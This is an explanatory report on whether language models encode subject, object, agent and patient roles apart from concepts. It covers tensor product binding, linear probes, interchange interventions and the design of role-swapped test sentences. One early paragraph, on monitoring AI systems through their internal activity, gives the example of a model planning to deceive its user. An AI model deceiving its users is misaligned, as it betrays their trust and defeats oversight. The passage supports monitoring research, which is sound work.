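# Testing whether language models represent subject and object roles separately from concepts

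## What it means to represent roles separately from concepts

A sentence about an event names the participants and specifies the role each one plays. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words and concepts (a doctor, a lawyer, an act of treating), but they describe different events. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually distinguish between these events in what they write. To learn how they do this internally, researchers read and alter the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence.

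A role is the part an entity plays in a clause or event, regardless of which entity it is. A filler is the concept that occupies a role, such as "doctor". A role-filler binding links a filler to the role it occupies. A role-swapped pair is two sentences with the same content words but opposite role assignments, like the two above.

A list of active concepts cannot distinguish "the doctor treats the lawyer" from "the lawyer treats the doctor", because both sentences give the same unordered set, {doctor, lawyer, treat}. Encoding the concepts as vectors (lists of numbers) does not help if the code simply adds them up. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the addition with toy values. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Addition gives the same total in any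 order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have identical codes. Something besides the concept vectors has to mark who did the chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and they raised it about brains long before anyone raised it about language models.

"Role" can mean a grammatical role or an event role. Subject and object are grammatical roles, fixed by the form of the sentence. Agent and patient are event roles: the agent acts and the patient is acted on. In "The doctor treated the lawyer", the doctor is both subject and agent. "The lawyer was treated by the doctor" describes the same event, so the doctor is still the agent, but the lawyer is now the subject. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*. They compare "the tiger punched the panther" with a passive sentence that has the same meaning,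 and with "the panther punched the tiger", which has the same grammatical form but swaps the agent and patient. An experiment that uses only active sentences with verbs like "punch" cannot distinguish grammatical roles from event roles, because the subject is always the agent. The subject also always comes first in these sentences, so the results could reflect word order instead.

The distinction matters in practice because some researchers hope to monitor AI systems by reading concepts off their internal activity before any output appears. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that "the model plans to deceive the user" contains the same concepts (model, user, plan, deceive) as "the user plans to deceive the model". The first would be cause for alarm about the AI system, while the second might describe a user whom the system has correctly identified as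 a fraudster. A monitor that lists concepts without showing who does what to whom would respond to both in the same way, so its value depends partly on whether roles are available in the activity it reads. Dawlah and colleagues tested one proposed source for such a monitor, a small part of a model's activity that researchers can translate into words.

### Where the question came from

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) criticised the neural networks of the day as models of the mind. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who had learned English by memorising a giant phrase book might know only one of these sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought resembles native speech in this respect, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.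 They called this property systematicity and explained it by proposing that the two mental representations have the same parts in a different arrangement.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a simpler alternative, in which a network has one feature for John-as-agent, another for the-girl-as-patient, and so on. Such a network can distinguish sentences that differ only in who is the agent and who is the patient. But if the features have no internal parts, John-as-agent is no more related to John-as-patient than to "has a handle", and the theory doesn't explain why a mind with one should have the other. The features also fail to record which patient goes with which verb when a sentence describes two events. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" have the same agents and the same patients, so they activate the same features. Finer features, such as one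 for being the agent who hates Sally, would fix this, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) set out a way for a network to have shared parts. The work "began as a response to this attack". It multiplies each filler's vector with a vector for its role and adds up the products. The codes for both doctor-and-lawyer sentences then use the same doctor vector and the same agent vector, and differ only in which filler is paired with which role.

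The 1988 argument does not settle whether present-day language models represent roles separately from concepts. Its premise is about people, so experimenters have to check whether a model that handles a sentence also handles it with the subject and object swapped. Even a model that always handles both versions may have learned them separately, since its vast training text contains many sentences with doctors in either role. Experimenters can still learn from the dispute to look for parts that a network reuses when the roles are swapped.

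Neuroscientists have looked for something similar in the brain. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people as they read sentences such as "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck". According to a later modelling paper, *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain*, a simple classifier could distinguish the two meanings from the signal in a part of the left temporal lobe. Frankland and Greene's 2020 follow-up, *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, used 240 sentences made from six nouns and eight verbs, and analysed scans of 48 people. They fitted statistical models to brain activity for 200 of the sentences at a time and scored the predictions on the other 40. The temporal region reused broad combinations, such as woman-as-agent, whatever the verb, while a region at the front of the brain reused narrow ones tied to a single verb, such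 as woman-as-chaser.

The study is a helpful precedent, but woman-as-agent still combines a filler with a role, so its reuse across verbs does not show that the brain has a code for "agent" that women, dogs and trucks all share. The study also distinguishes the general role "agent" from roles specific to one verb, such as "treater". This distinction is easy to miss when testing a language model, because the two roles would look the same if the test set had only one verb.

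### How a language model processes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to this vector. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Dawlah and colleagues tested, has 64 layers and a vector of 5,120 numbers for each token. An activation is the value of such a vector at one point in the process. The read site is the layer and token at which a researcher reads or changes an activation.

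Information moves between tokens through attention. Components known as attention heads compute, for each token, a set of weights over other tokens, and then mix in information from those tokens in proportion. In models built to generate text, attention runs only backwards: a token's vector can draw on that token and on earlier ones, never on later ones. (BERT, an older model that Denning and colleagues included, attends in both directions.)

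"The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor". If the text before them is also the same, a generating model produces the same vector at "doctor" in both sentences, at every layer, because that vector depends only on the text up to that point. The vector therefore can't show whether the doctor is the agent or the patient. The token "lawyer" comes after the verb and can carry role information, as can the full stop, where Denning and colleagues took their main readings from the generating models.

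At the end of the stack the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. To compare two possible answers, researchers take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the log-odds:

log-odds = log( P(doctor) / P(lawyer) ) = z(doctor) − z(lawyer)

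Here z is a logit. The two expressions are equal because softmax divides by the same total for both words, and that total cancels. The value is positive when the model gives "doctor" a higher probability than "lawyer", and negative when it gives "doctor" a lower one.

In a worked example, Dawlah and colleagues follow each sentence with the question "Who treated someone?" and the beginning of an answer, so that the next word should name the agent. The log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" were +8.75 after "The doctor treated the lawyer" (a probability above 0.99 on "doctor"), −2.38 after "The lawyer treated the doctor", and −1.00 after "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". In the passive sentence the doctor is the subject and comes first, but the model still correctly preferred "lawyer", though with a probability of only about 0.73. Its answers therefore followed the event roles in all three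 cases, but the strength of the preference varied considerably with the form of the sentence.

### Reading an activation and changing it

The usual tool for reading roles from activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the results, and outputs "agent" or "patient" depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on sentences with known roles, then measures accuracy on sentences not used for fitting. High accuracy means that activations at that site contain information about the role that a weighted sum can extract. However, the researcher chose what the probe detects, so high accuracy does not show that any later layer uses this information.

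To find out whether the model relies on an activation, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on one prompt (the base) but replace a chosen activation with the one from another prompt (the source). For example, the base might be "The doctor treated the lawyer" and the source "The lawyer treated the doctor". If the replacement makes the model answer that the lawyer did the treating, the answer depends on something in that activation. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation, such as one that points from "patient" towards "agent". Ablation removes part of the activation to see which abilities suffer.

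An edit can target the role of a single word. McCoy and colleagues took a model's internal code for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed the position of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A probe could not have shown this, because probing doesn't change the model's behaviour.

Interventions can also mislead. An edit may have no effect simply because it was too weak. A large effect may come from general damage to the model, so researchers compare the edit with random edits of the same size. An edit can also change the answer without changing the roles. For example, an edit that raises the logit of "doctor" by the same amount after every sentence will make the model name the doctor as the agent more often, but only because it now favors that word. Dawlah and colleagues distinguish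 what a model reports about roles (readout) from its internal assignment of entities to roles (computation). They judge an edit by whether it changes the difference between sentences in which the doctor is the agent and sentences in which the doctor is the patient. A uniform preference for "doctor" does not affect that difference.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Accuracy on questions about roles measures a model's behaviour. The three models that Dawlah and colleagues tested answered such questions correctly between 79% and 99% of the time. Denning and colleagues argue that these scores are weak evidence of what a model represents internally. A model can answer correctly by using a memorised template or by judging plausibility. For example, it can identify who did the kicking in "the ball was kicked by the boy" without using grammar, because balls do not kick. A model that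 answers wrongly may still have registered the roles but mishandled the question. Denning and colleagues therefore examined the activations instead of asking questions, but this method does not connect the activations to anything the model does.

A probe's accuracy at decoding roles can differ sharply from the model's accuracy at answering questions about them. Qwen3.6-27B, the weakest of the three at answering, got 79% of the role questions right, yet a linear probe on its residual stream recovered the role with 98.9% accuracy. The residual stream therefore contained role information that the answers did not fully reflect. But the probe had seen the same pairs of entities during fitting, so it could have reached that score by learning separate cues for doctor-as-agent, nurse-as-agent and so on. These are the unrelated features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

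Of the three, it is hardest to establish whether the model uses a role code that is independent of the filler, because this takes two kinds of evidence. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the code. Showing that the code is the same for different fillers requires testing it on entities, or combinations of entity and role, that were not used to find it. A model with a separate feature for every combination could answer every question correctly, give a probe near-perfect accuracy, and respond to edits of those features without having a general representation of "agent".

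McCoy and colleagues ran a test of this more demanding kind. They fitted an equation with separate filler and role vectors to the activations of neural networks, using sentences in which "scientist" appeared but never as the subject. The equation still worked when "scientist" did become the subject, which is hard to explain if each combination of filler and role has its own code. The test used a grammatical role, so further work is needed to extend the result to agent and patient. A code for subjects would treat the scientist the same way in "The scientist helped the lawyer", where the scientist is the agent, and "The scientist was helped by the lawyer", where the scientist is the patient.

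## Forms a role code could take, and what each predicts

Each formula in this section describes a different way a model could encode "The doctor treated the lawyer". The formulas make different predictions about probes and interventions, so experiments can help choose between them. Here f_doctor is the vector for the concept "doctor", r_agent is the vector for the agent role, and h is an activation. The formulas omit the verb because it contributes the same amount to a sentence and to its role-swapped partner. Derivations that name no study are worked out from the formulas and are not published findings.

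### Five candidate codes

In a concepts-only code, the activation is the sum of the concept vectors:

h = f_doctor + f_lawyer

The swapped sentence has the same sum. McCoy and colleagues use this code as a null hypothesis. They give every word the same role, "present", and check whether the result can replace a network's real activations. A model that answers role questions well can't rely on such a code alone, but part of the model might still use one. Dawlah and colleagues tested this possibility.

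A pair code has a separate, unanalysed vector for each combination of filler and role:

h = v_doctor-as-agent + v_lawyer-as-patient

The two sentences now have different codes, but the vectors are unrelated features of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, add that a vector for every word in every syntactic position would require a "hopelessly large" number of concepts. This is a strong argument when applied to a whole language, but it is weak when there are only two roles. Zhang and McCoy's test sentences take their subjects and objects from 77 occupations, which would need 79 vectors with separate fillers and roles, or 154 with a pair code. A large model has room for 154 vectors, so only experiments can rule the pair code out.

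An order code links each concept to its place in the text instead of its role:

h = bind(f_doctor, first) + bind(f_lawyer, second)

Here "bind" means any rule that links a filler to a slot. A model could store the words in order, including "was" and "by", and work out the agent only when a question requires it. If all the test sentences have the same form, we can't separate word order from role. McCoy and colleagues point out that in sentences like "The photographer called the teacher", the subject is always the second word from the left and the fourth from the right.

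Mixing active and passive sentences helps. A sentence family is a set of four sentences that cross the role of one entity with its position:

- The doctor treated the lawyer. (agent, first)
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor. (agent, second)
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer. (patient, first)
- The lawyer treated the doctor. (patient, second)

If the code records only which noun came first and whether the sentence is passive, no weighted sum of these two facts gives the right role for all four sentences, because the doctor is the agent when "doctor" comes first in an active sentence or second in a passive one. A code that records each noun's word position is harder to rule out. The second noun is the fifth word in the active sentences and the seventh in the passive ones, so "doctor" is the seventh word only when the doctor is the agent. A linear probe could use such cues to recover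 the role perfectly from a code that contains no roles.

An added-tag code keeps each entity at its own token and adds a role vector there:

h at "doctor" = f_doctor + r_agent

h at "lawyer" = f_lawyer + r_patient

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a formula of this kind for a related problem and found evidence for it in several models. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. In their account, "Alice" and "France" share one tag, "Bob" and "Thailand" share another, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's tag. These tags mark which things belong together, not who acts on whom, so tags for "agent" and "patient" would extend the proposal.

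The tensor product representation, Smolensky's proposal, multiplies fillers and roles instead of adding them:

H = f_doctor ⊗ r_agent + f_lawyer ⊗ r_patient

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. The products form a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. The code for the sentence is the sum of these grids, H. A transformer's activation is a list of numbers, so McCoy and colleagues lay H out as a list and apply a linear transformation, h = W vec(H) + b, with W and b fitted to the model.

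### A worked example

Take doctor = (1, 0), lawyer = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The product doctor ⊗ agent is a grid with a 1 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and lawyer ⊗ patient has its 1 at the bottom right. When the roles are swapped, doctor ⊗ patient has its 1 at the top right and lawyer ⊗ agent has its 1 at the bottom left. The totals are:

| What the code adds up | "The doctor treated the lawyer" | "The lawyer treated the doctor" |
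|---|---|---|
| Concepts | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Concepts and role vectors, in one pooled vector | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Tensor products | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Only the tensor products distinguish the sentences. To find out who the agent is, multiply the grid by an unbinding vector, u_agent, chosen so that its dot product with r_agent is 1 and its dot product with r_patient is 0:

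H u_agent = f_doctor (r_agent · u_agent) + f_lawyer (r_patient · u_agent) = f_doctor

In the example, u_agent is (1, 0), which selects the first column of the grid. That column is (1, 0), or "doctor", in the original sentence and (0, 1), or "lawyer", in the swapped one.

Unbinding can work even if the role vectors aren't at right angles. If patient were (1, 1) instead, the grid for the original sentence would have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the unbinding vector (1, −1) would still recover (1, 0). According to Zhang and McCoy, exact unbinding vectors exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires each role vector to have at least as many numbers as there are roles. If agent and patient had the same vector, the tensor code would distinguish the sentences no better than the concepts-only code.

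Summing all the concept and role vectors can't show which entity has which role, whatever vectors are chosen, because the sum contains doctor, lawyer, agent and patient once each whichever way round the roles are. Added tags therefore bind only while each entity keeps its own token, and even then the tags need directions of their own. With the numbers above, doctor + patient and lawyer + agent are both (1, 1), so the two tokens in the swapped sentence would have the same vector. If fillers occupy the first two of four numbers and roles the last two, doctor-as-patient becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and lawyer-as-agent becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), though the pooled total is still (1, 1, 1, 1) for both sentences. A later token can use the tags without pooling everything, for example if an attention head gives most of its weight to the token with the agent tag and copies the filler from there.

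Other kinds of multiplication can bind fillers to roles. The elementwise product multiplies the first number of the filler by the first number of the role, the second by the second, and so on. It gives (1, 1) for the original sentence and (0, 0) for the swapped one. These codes differ, but neither entity can be recovered from the second. Longer vectors reduce this problem. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compared binding rules on recurrent neural networks, which read their input one item at a time, using sequences of digits. Filler and role vectors of 20 numbers were enough for the tensor product but not for the elementwise product, which did roughly as well with vectors of 60. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major binding rules of this family are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear transformation. A good fit therefore shows that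 fillers and roles combine by some kind of multiplication, but not which kind.

### Why a role probe may not transfer to new pairs

Held-out pair transfer is a probe's accuracy on pairs of entities that were absent from its training. It seems like an obvious test of whether a model has a general code for "agent", since a probe trained on doctors and nurses should then work on drivers and passengers. For one common kind of probe, this reasoning is wrong. The argument is analysis, and it starts by subtracting the tensor code for the swapped sentence from the code for the original:

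f_doctor ⊗ r_agent + f_lawyer ⊗ r_patient − f_doctor ⊗ r_patient − f_lawyer ⊗ r_agent

= (f_doctor − f_lawyer) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

In the worked example, this is the grid with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It also follows from a formula that Zhang and McCoy derive for replacing fillers. Replacing the filler of one role changes the code by the difference between the old and new fillers, multiplied by the vector for that role, and a swap makes two such changes.

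The role difference, r_agent − r_patient, is the same for every pair of entities. But it appears only in a product with the difference between two particular entities. Consider a linear probe that looks at one pooled vector and reports whether a chosen target entity is the agent. Trained on sentences about a doctor (the target) and a nurse, its natural weights are (f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient). On sentences about a driver (the new target) and a passenger, its score changes with the roles by

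[(f_doctor − f_nurse) · (f_driver − f_passenger)] × |r_agent − r_patient|²

The second factor is always positive if the roles have different vectors, so the dot product in brackets determines the result. The probe ranks the two new sentences correctly if the dot product is positive, can't separate them if it is zero, and ranks them in reverse if it is negative. The result therefore depends on whether doctors differ from nurses in the same way that drivers differ from passengers, not on whether the model has a general agent role.

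Accuracy also depends on which member of the pair is the target. Making the passenger the target instead of the driver reverses every correct label for the new pair but leaves the activations at the end of the sentence unchanged, so an accuracy of 30% would become 70%. If both members of each pair serve as targets, the same activation is labeled "agent" for one target and "patient" for the other, so no probe can beat chance unless it also receives the identity of the target.

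Dawlah and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind. At the end of the sentence, their probes were nearly perfect on familiar pairs but about 28% accurate on a held-out pair, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the reversal to the probing setup. The derivation suggests one way the setup could cause it, but their main experiment had only three pairs, too few to confirm this explanation.

A probe that unbinds the agent avoids the problem. It returns a filler vector for the agent role, which the researcher compares with the vectors for the candidates. Zhang and McCoy show that this is still a linear probe, because undoing the transformation W, unbinding a role and scoring the result against a list of fillers combine into a single set of weights. Under a tensor code, the unbinding part should work for any entity, including one that never appeared in that role during the probe's training.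 The list of fillers must still include the new entity's vector, which researchers can obtain from sentences where the entity has another role, provided that the code uses the same filler vector in both roles.

Dawlah and colleagues write that reading a role from a tensor code requires a probe that multiplies numbers within the activation, so they added a quadratic probe. But a weighted sum is enough if the entity is fixed, because an unbinding vector for "doctor" recovers the doctor's role just as one for "agent" recovers the agent. Multiplication is useful when the probe has to recognise a role at the entity's own token for any entity. Multiplying the grid f ⊗ r by itself in the right order gives r ⊗ r times the squared length of f, which keeps the role and removes the filler's direction. On a pooled vector, this still doesn't identify which entity is the target.

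If all the fillers share a component, such as one for being a person, a linear probe at the entity's own token can detect that component multiplied by the role difference, but in the pooled swap difference the shared component cancels out. In Dawlah and colleagues' experiment, the entity tokens allowed some transfer, with accuracies of 59% to 64% from the full residual stream. Either a tensor code with a shared component or an added tag could produce this result.

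### What backward-only attention rules out

Some of these codes cannot occur at some tokens, whatever a model has learned. In a left-to-right language model, an activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token, so "doctor" has the same activation in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". If no earlier text reveals the roles, the model can encode the first noun's event role only at later tokens.

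The limit also caps probe accuracy at 75% on an active-passive family. The target comes first in two of the family's four sentences. Its activation is the same in both, but the correct label is "agent" in one and "patient" in the other, so any probe gets exactly one of them right, and at most three of the four. This makes the 59% to 64% that Dawlah and colleagues report for entity tokens look somewhat better, to the extent that their other sentence types also contain no role cues before the first noun.

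Even after the verb, it may be unclear whether the doctor is the agent. "The doctor treated" could still continue "by the lawyer recovered", which would make the doctor the patient, meaning the one being treated. A model may represent the doctor as the probable agent at this point, but that is a prediction about the rest of the sentence. Grammatical roles are easier to predict because "the doctor" is the subject in both the active and the passive sentence. A tag for "subject" could therefore appear at the first noun and usually be right.

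An added-tag code for agent and patient therefore has to be more complicated than its formula. The second noun can have a tag at its own token, and if there are only two participants, that tag could also determine the first noun's role by elimination. Otherwise, the model has to encode the first noun's role at a later token, together with something that identifies the noun. BERT and other models that attend in both directions don't have this limit.

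The full stop comes after the whole sentence, so its activation can include both participants and both roles. A purely additive code of concepts and roles would produce the same sum there for a sentence and its swapped partner. High accuracy from a linear probe at the full stop, such as the 97.5% to 98.9% that Dawlah and colleagues found on familiar pairs, therefore rules out that code at that site. It is compatible with pair vectors, tensor products, an order code that counts words, and a code that gives the agent more weight, such as 2f_doctor + f_lawyer. This last code is a tensor product in which each role vector is a single number, so exact unbinding is impossible because two single numbers can't be linearly independent.

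### Exchanges and unseen combinations

Two kinds of interchange intervention test different things. A filler exchange puts a new concept in the same role, for example by replacing the doctor in "the doctor treats the lawyer" with a nurse. A role exchange swaps the roles of the original concepts, giving "the lawyer treats the doctor."

A successful filler exchange is weak evidence about the form of the code. In a tensor code, replacing the doctor with the nurse adds (f_nurse − f_doctor) ⊗ r_agent, whoever the patient is. Zhang and McCoy use this property to explain why differences between activations form analogies. For example, changing the middle digit from 1 to 5 has the same effect on the code in "2 1 7" as in "3 1 0". A pair code predicts this too, since both changes replace the vector for 1-in-the-middle with the vector for 5-in-the-middle. Even a concepts-only code predicts it. The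 analogies support a code that adds up its parts, but they don't show that the parts contain separate fillers and roles.

A role exchange is more informative if the researcher computes the edit from other entities. Copying a complete activation from the swapped sentence would work for an added-tag, tensor or pair code, because the copy includes whatever the code contains. In an added-tag code, the same shift, r_patient − r_agent, turns any agent into a patient, and the other participant needs the opposite shift so that the sentence doesn't end up with two patients. In a tensor code, the shift for the doctor is f_doctor ⊗ (r_patient − r_agent), which differs from the shift for the lawyer. One linear transformation of the role part still converts every filler-as-agent into the corresponding filler-as-patient, whereas a pair code has no rule shared across entities.

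Exchanges can also separate roles from order. Suppose an edit copies only the links between nouns and slots from "The lawyer was treated by the doctor" into "The doctor treated the lawyer". If the slots are roles, the edit should change nothing, because the roles are the same in both sentences. If the slots are positions, the lawyer now comes first in an active sentence, so the model should name the lawyer as the agent. The edit has to leave out the information that the source was passive, or the model should still name the doctor in both cases.

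The location of an exchange also matters, as Feng and Steinhardt showed with a task that did not fit their own tag account. They gave a language model two options, "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a review to classify. They then copied in activations from a prompt with the letters swapped, but only at the end of the option words and the space after them. This almost completely switched the model's answers, even though those tokens were the same in both prompts. Under an added-tag code, the copying should have had no effect, because each option and its tag were also the same. The activations at the option must have included its letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Their result does not show whether the combined code was a pair code or a tensor product.

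Testing on unseen role-filler pairs, as in the "scientist" test by McCoy and colleagues, is the clearest way to distinguish a tensor code from a pair code. If the doctor is never the agent in the sentences used for fitting, the missing vector can still be estimated under a tensor code by combining f_doctor with r_agent, but under a pair code the fit gives no information about it.

Such a test needs a suitable baseline, because elimination can produce the right answer. If only doctor-as-agent is new and the fit correctly identifies the lawyer as the patient, the doctor is the only candidate left for agent. McCoy and colleagues calculate that if a sentence has n unseen pairs, a code without systematic binding can still allow 1/n! accuracy. This is 100% for one unseen pair and 50% for two, so a two-participant sentence tests little unless both pairs are new. They also tried the method on artificial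 networks whose codes they knew. The fits extended to unseen pairs only when the networks combined fillers and roles systematically.

The predictions in the table are this report's analysis, except where the text credits a study. They assume a model that generates text, balanced sentence families, and readings taken at the end of the sentence for every code except the added tag.

| Code | Role probe on familiar pairs | Transfer to new pairs | Filler exchange | Role exchange | Unseen role-filler pairs |
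|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | Chance | Chance | Changes the concepts but not who has which role | No effect | Chance |
| One vector per pair | High | No reliable transfer | Works if the source contains the new pair | Works by copying; an edit computed from other entities fails | No better than elimination |
| Word order only | Can't be right for a whole family, unless the code counts words | No general role to transfer; position may transfer | The new concept takes over the position | Follows the order of the nouns, even if the source has the same roles | Depends on whether the filler is familiar in that position |
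| Role vector added at the entity's token | Up to 100% at the second noun; chance at the first | Yes, at the second noun | The new concept takes over the tag | One shift works for every entity, at tokens that have a tag | Works |
| Tensor product | High | A probe for "the target is the agent" may fail or reverse; a probe that unbinds the agent should transfer | The new concept takes over the role | One linear transformation works for every entity, but the shift differs | Works |

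## Building the role-swapped sentences

Models can often find the agent in ordinary text without working out the grammar, so researchers who test on such text may wrongly conclude that a model encodes roles. They therefore write their own test sentences, usually from templates, so that each simple shortcut gives the wrong answer about half the time.

### Events that could go either way

Readers can identify the agent in "The boy kicked the ball" from plausibility alone. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often plausibility is enough. They took a verb, its subject and its object from naturally occurring sentences, shuffled them, removed the grammatical endings, and asked native speakers which noun did the action. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers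 about 87%. A neural network given a similar task had a median accuracy of 87% across 30 languages, though it saw the words with their endings. A probe that identifies the agent in 89% of ordinary sentences might therefore be detecting only plausibility.

Subject and object roles are harder to guess in sentences about what people do to each other. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of "Ray helped Lu" and "Lu helped Ray". Most role experiments use sentences like these, with two people and a verb such as "help", "push" or "thank".

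Some verbs still make one order of the nouns more plausible. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) lists ten agent-patient reversals, including "The teacher taught the student", "The doctor examined the patient" and "The lion hunted the zebra", each with its swapped partner. The list was a control for word order in a study of ambiguous words, and it suits that purpose. Most of the pairs would be a poor choice for a role experiment, because the swapped sentence describes something that rarely or never happens, such as a patient examining a doctor or a zebra hunting a lion.

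If a test includes both versions of each sentence, a model can't score well by relying on plausibility. A model that always names the lion as the hunter gets exactly half of the answers right. But a probe can still mistake plausibility for role, because the model's activations may reflect that "The zebra hunted the lion" is odd. Suppose the target in every pair is the likelier agent (the lion, the teacher, the doctor). Then the target is the agent in every plausible sentence and the patient in every odd one, so a probe that detects oddness will appear to detect roles. It will even work on new pairs, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a general role code. To avoid this, they can choose events that are about equally likely in both directions, and check this by comparing the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. They can also make the less likely agent the target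 in half of the pairs.

### Names, positions and constructions

Dawlah and colleagues read the model's answer from the probability of one token, so they checked that every name for a participant was a single token in both the Qwen and Gemma tokenizers. If a tokenizer split "paramedic" into "param" and "edic", the probability of "param" would also cover "parameter". A split name also has more than one possible read site and shifts the position of every later word.

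The next shortcut is to treat the first noun as the agent. This rule is always right in a set of active sentences, but it is right for only two of the four sentences in a sentence family.

Dawlah and colleagues built families from four constructions: active and passive sentences, clefts, relative clauses and datives. A cleft moves one participant to the front for emphasis, as in "It was the lawyer that the doctor treated". A relative clause puts the event inside a description, as in "The lawyer that the doctor treated went home". A dative describes a transfer, as in "The doctor gave the lawyer a book". The second person in a dative is a recipient and not strictly a patient, so Dawlah and colleagues report datives separately. They used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and wrote 50 families for each combination of pair and construction, for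 a total of 600 families, or 2,400 sentences.

Some experiments that compare whole sentences need a control for shared words, because it is otherwise hard to know how much of the similarity between two activations comes from the words alone. In one of their two experiments, Denning and colleagues started with 94 active sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author". For each sentence they wrote a passive with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active with the roles swapped ("The author saved the lawyer"). In two further versions, they replaced the nouns and verb with near-synonyms. One keeps the roles and the construction ("The attorney rescued the writer"), and the other changes both ("The attorney was rescued by the writer").

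### A worked family

Dawlah and colleagues publish the doctor and lawyer family in full. The doctor is the target, and the question "Who treated someone?" follows each sentence.

| Sentence | Doctor's role and position | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent, first | 0.9938 | 0.0002 | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent, second | 0.9954 | 0.0002 | +8.37 |
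| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient, first | 0.2671 | 0.7261 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient, second | 0.0845 | 0.9086 | −2.38 |

To get a single number for the effect of the role, average over the two positions and subtract:

agent: (8.75 + 8.37) / 2 = 8.56

patient: (−1.00 − 2.38) / 2 = −1.69

role gap: 8.56 − (−1.69) = 10.25

A gap of 10.25 means that making the doctor the agent multiplies the odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" by about 28,000. Dawlah and colleagues later base their binding score on how interventions change this gap.

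The subtraction removes any constant preference for one of the names. That preference is considerable in this family. The midpoint between 8.56 and −1.69 shows that the model favours "doctor" by about 3.4, and the role moves the log-odds by 5.1 in either direction from there. Plausibility is the likelier explanation for this lean, since treating people is a doctor's job. If so, the lean should shrink with a verb like "thanked". Dawlah and colleagues instead attribute it to the model being more confident in naming the agent than in declining to name the patient. But the model has an agent to name in all four sentences, because the lawyer is the agent when the doctor is the patient, and it is more confident when the agent is the doctor.

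Averaging over position removes a general preference for the noun that comes first. The mean log-odds are 3.88 when "doctor" comes first and 3.00 when it comes second, so this preference adds about 0.9. Averaging also removes any constant effect of the passive, because each role has one active and one passive sentence.

It does not remove the effect of position and voice in combination. Write R = +1 if the doctor is the agent and −1 if the doctor is the patient, P = +1 if "doctor" comes first and −1 if it comes second, and V = +1 for an active sentence and −1 for a passive one. In all four sentences,

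R = P × V

The role gap and the joint effect of position and voice are therefore the same number. A model with no role code could follow a crude rule of naming the first noun unless the sentence contains "by", and the second noun if it does. It would get all four sentences right and could have a gap of 10.25. Dawlah and colleagues write that role is the only factor left after averaging over position and construction. This is true of position and construction taken separately, but no calculation on these four numbers can distinguish a role code from the crude rule, so other sentences are needed.

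### Defeating the "by" rule

Denning and colleagues identified a shortcut when they planned an experiment on pairs of sentences. Their classifier had to decide whether the two sentences had the same agent and patient or had them swapped. If the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by", the meaning is the same, so a classifier can get the answer from noun order and the word "by" without any information about roles.

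The researchers wrote sentences about giving, each with a giver, a recipient and a gift. The sentences use 12 structures, seven active and five passive. The structures also differ in whether they mark the recipient with "to" and in which participant, if any, a cleft moves to the front. The simplest is "The man gave the woman the milk". Others are "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman" and "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each structure appears once with the man giving and once with the woman giving, which makes 24 sentences per set. The 50 sets contain 1,200 sentences.

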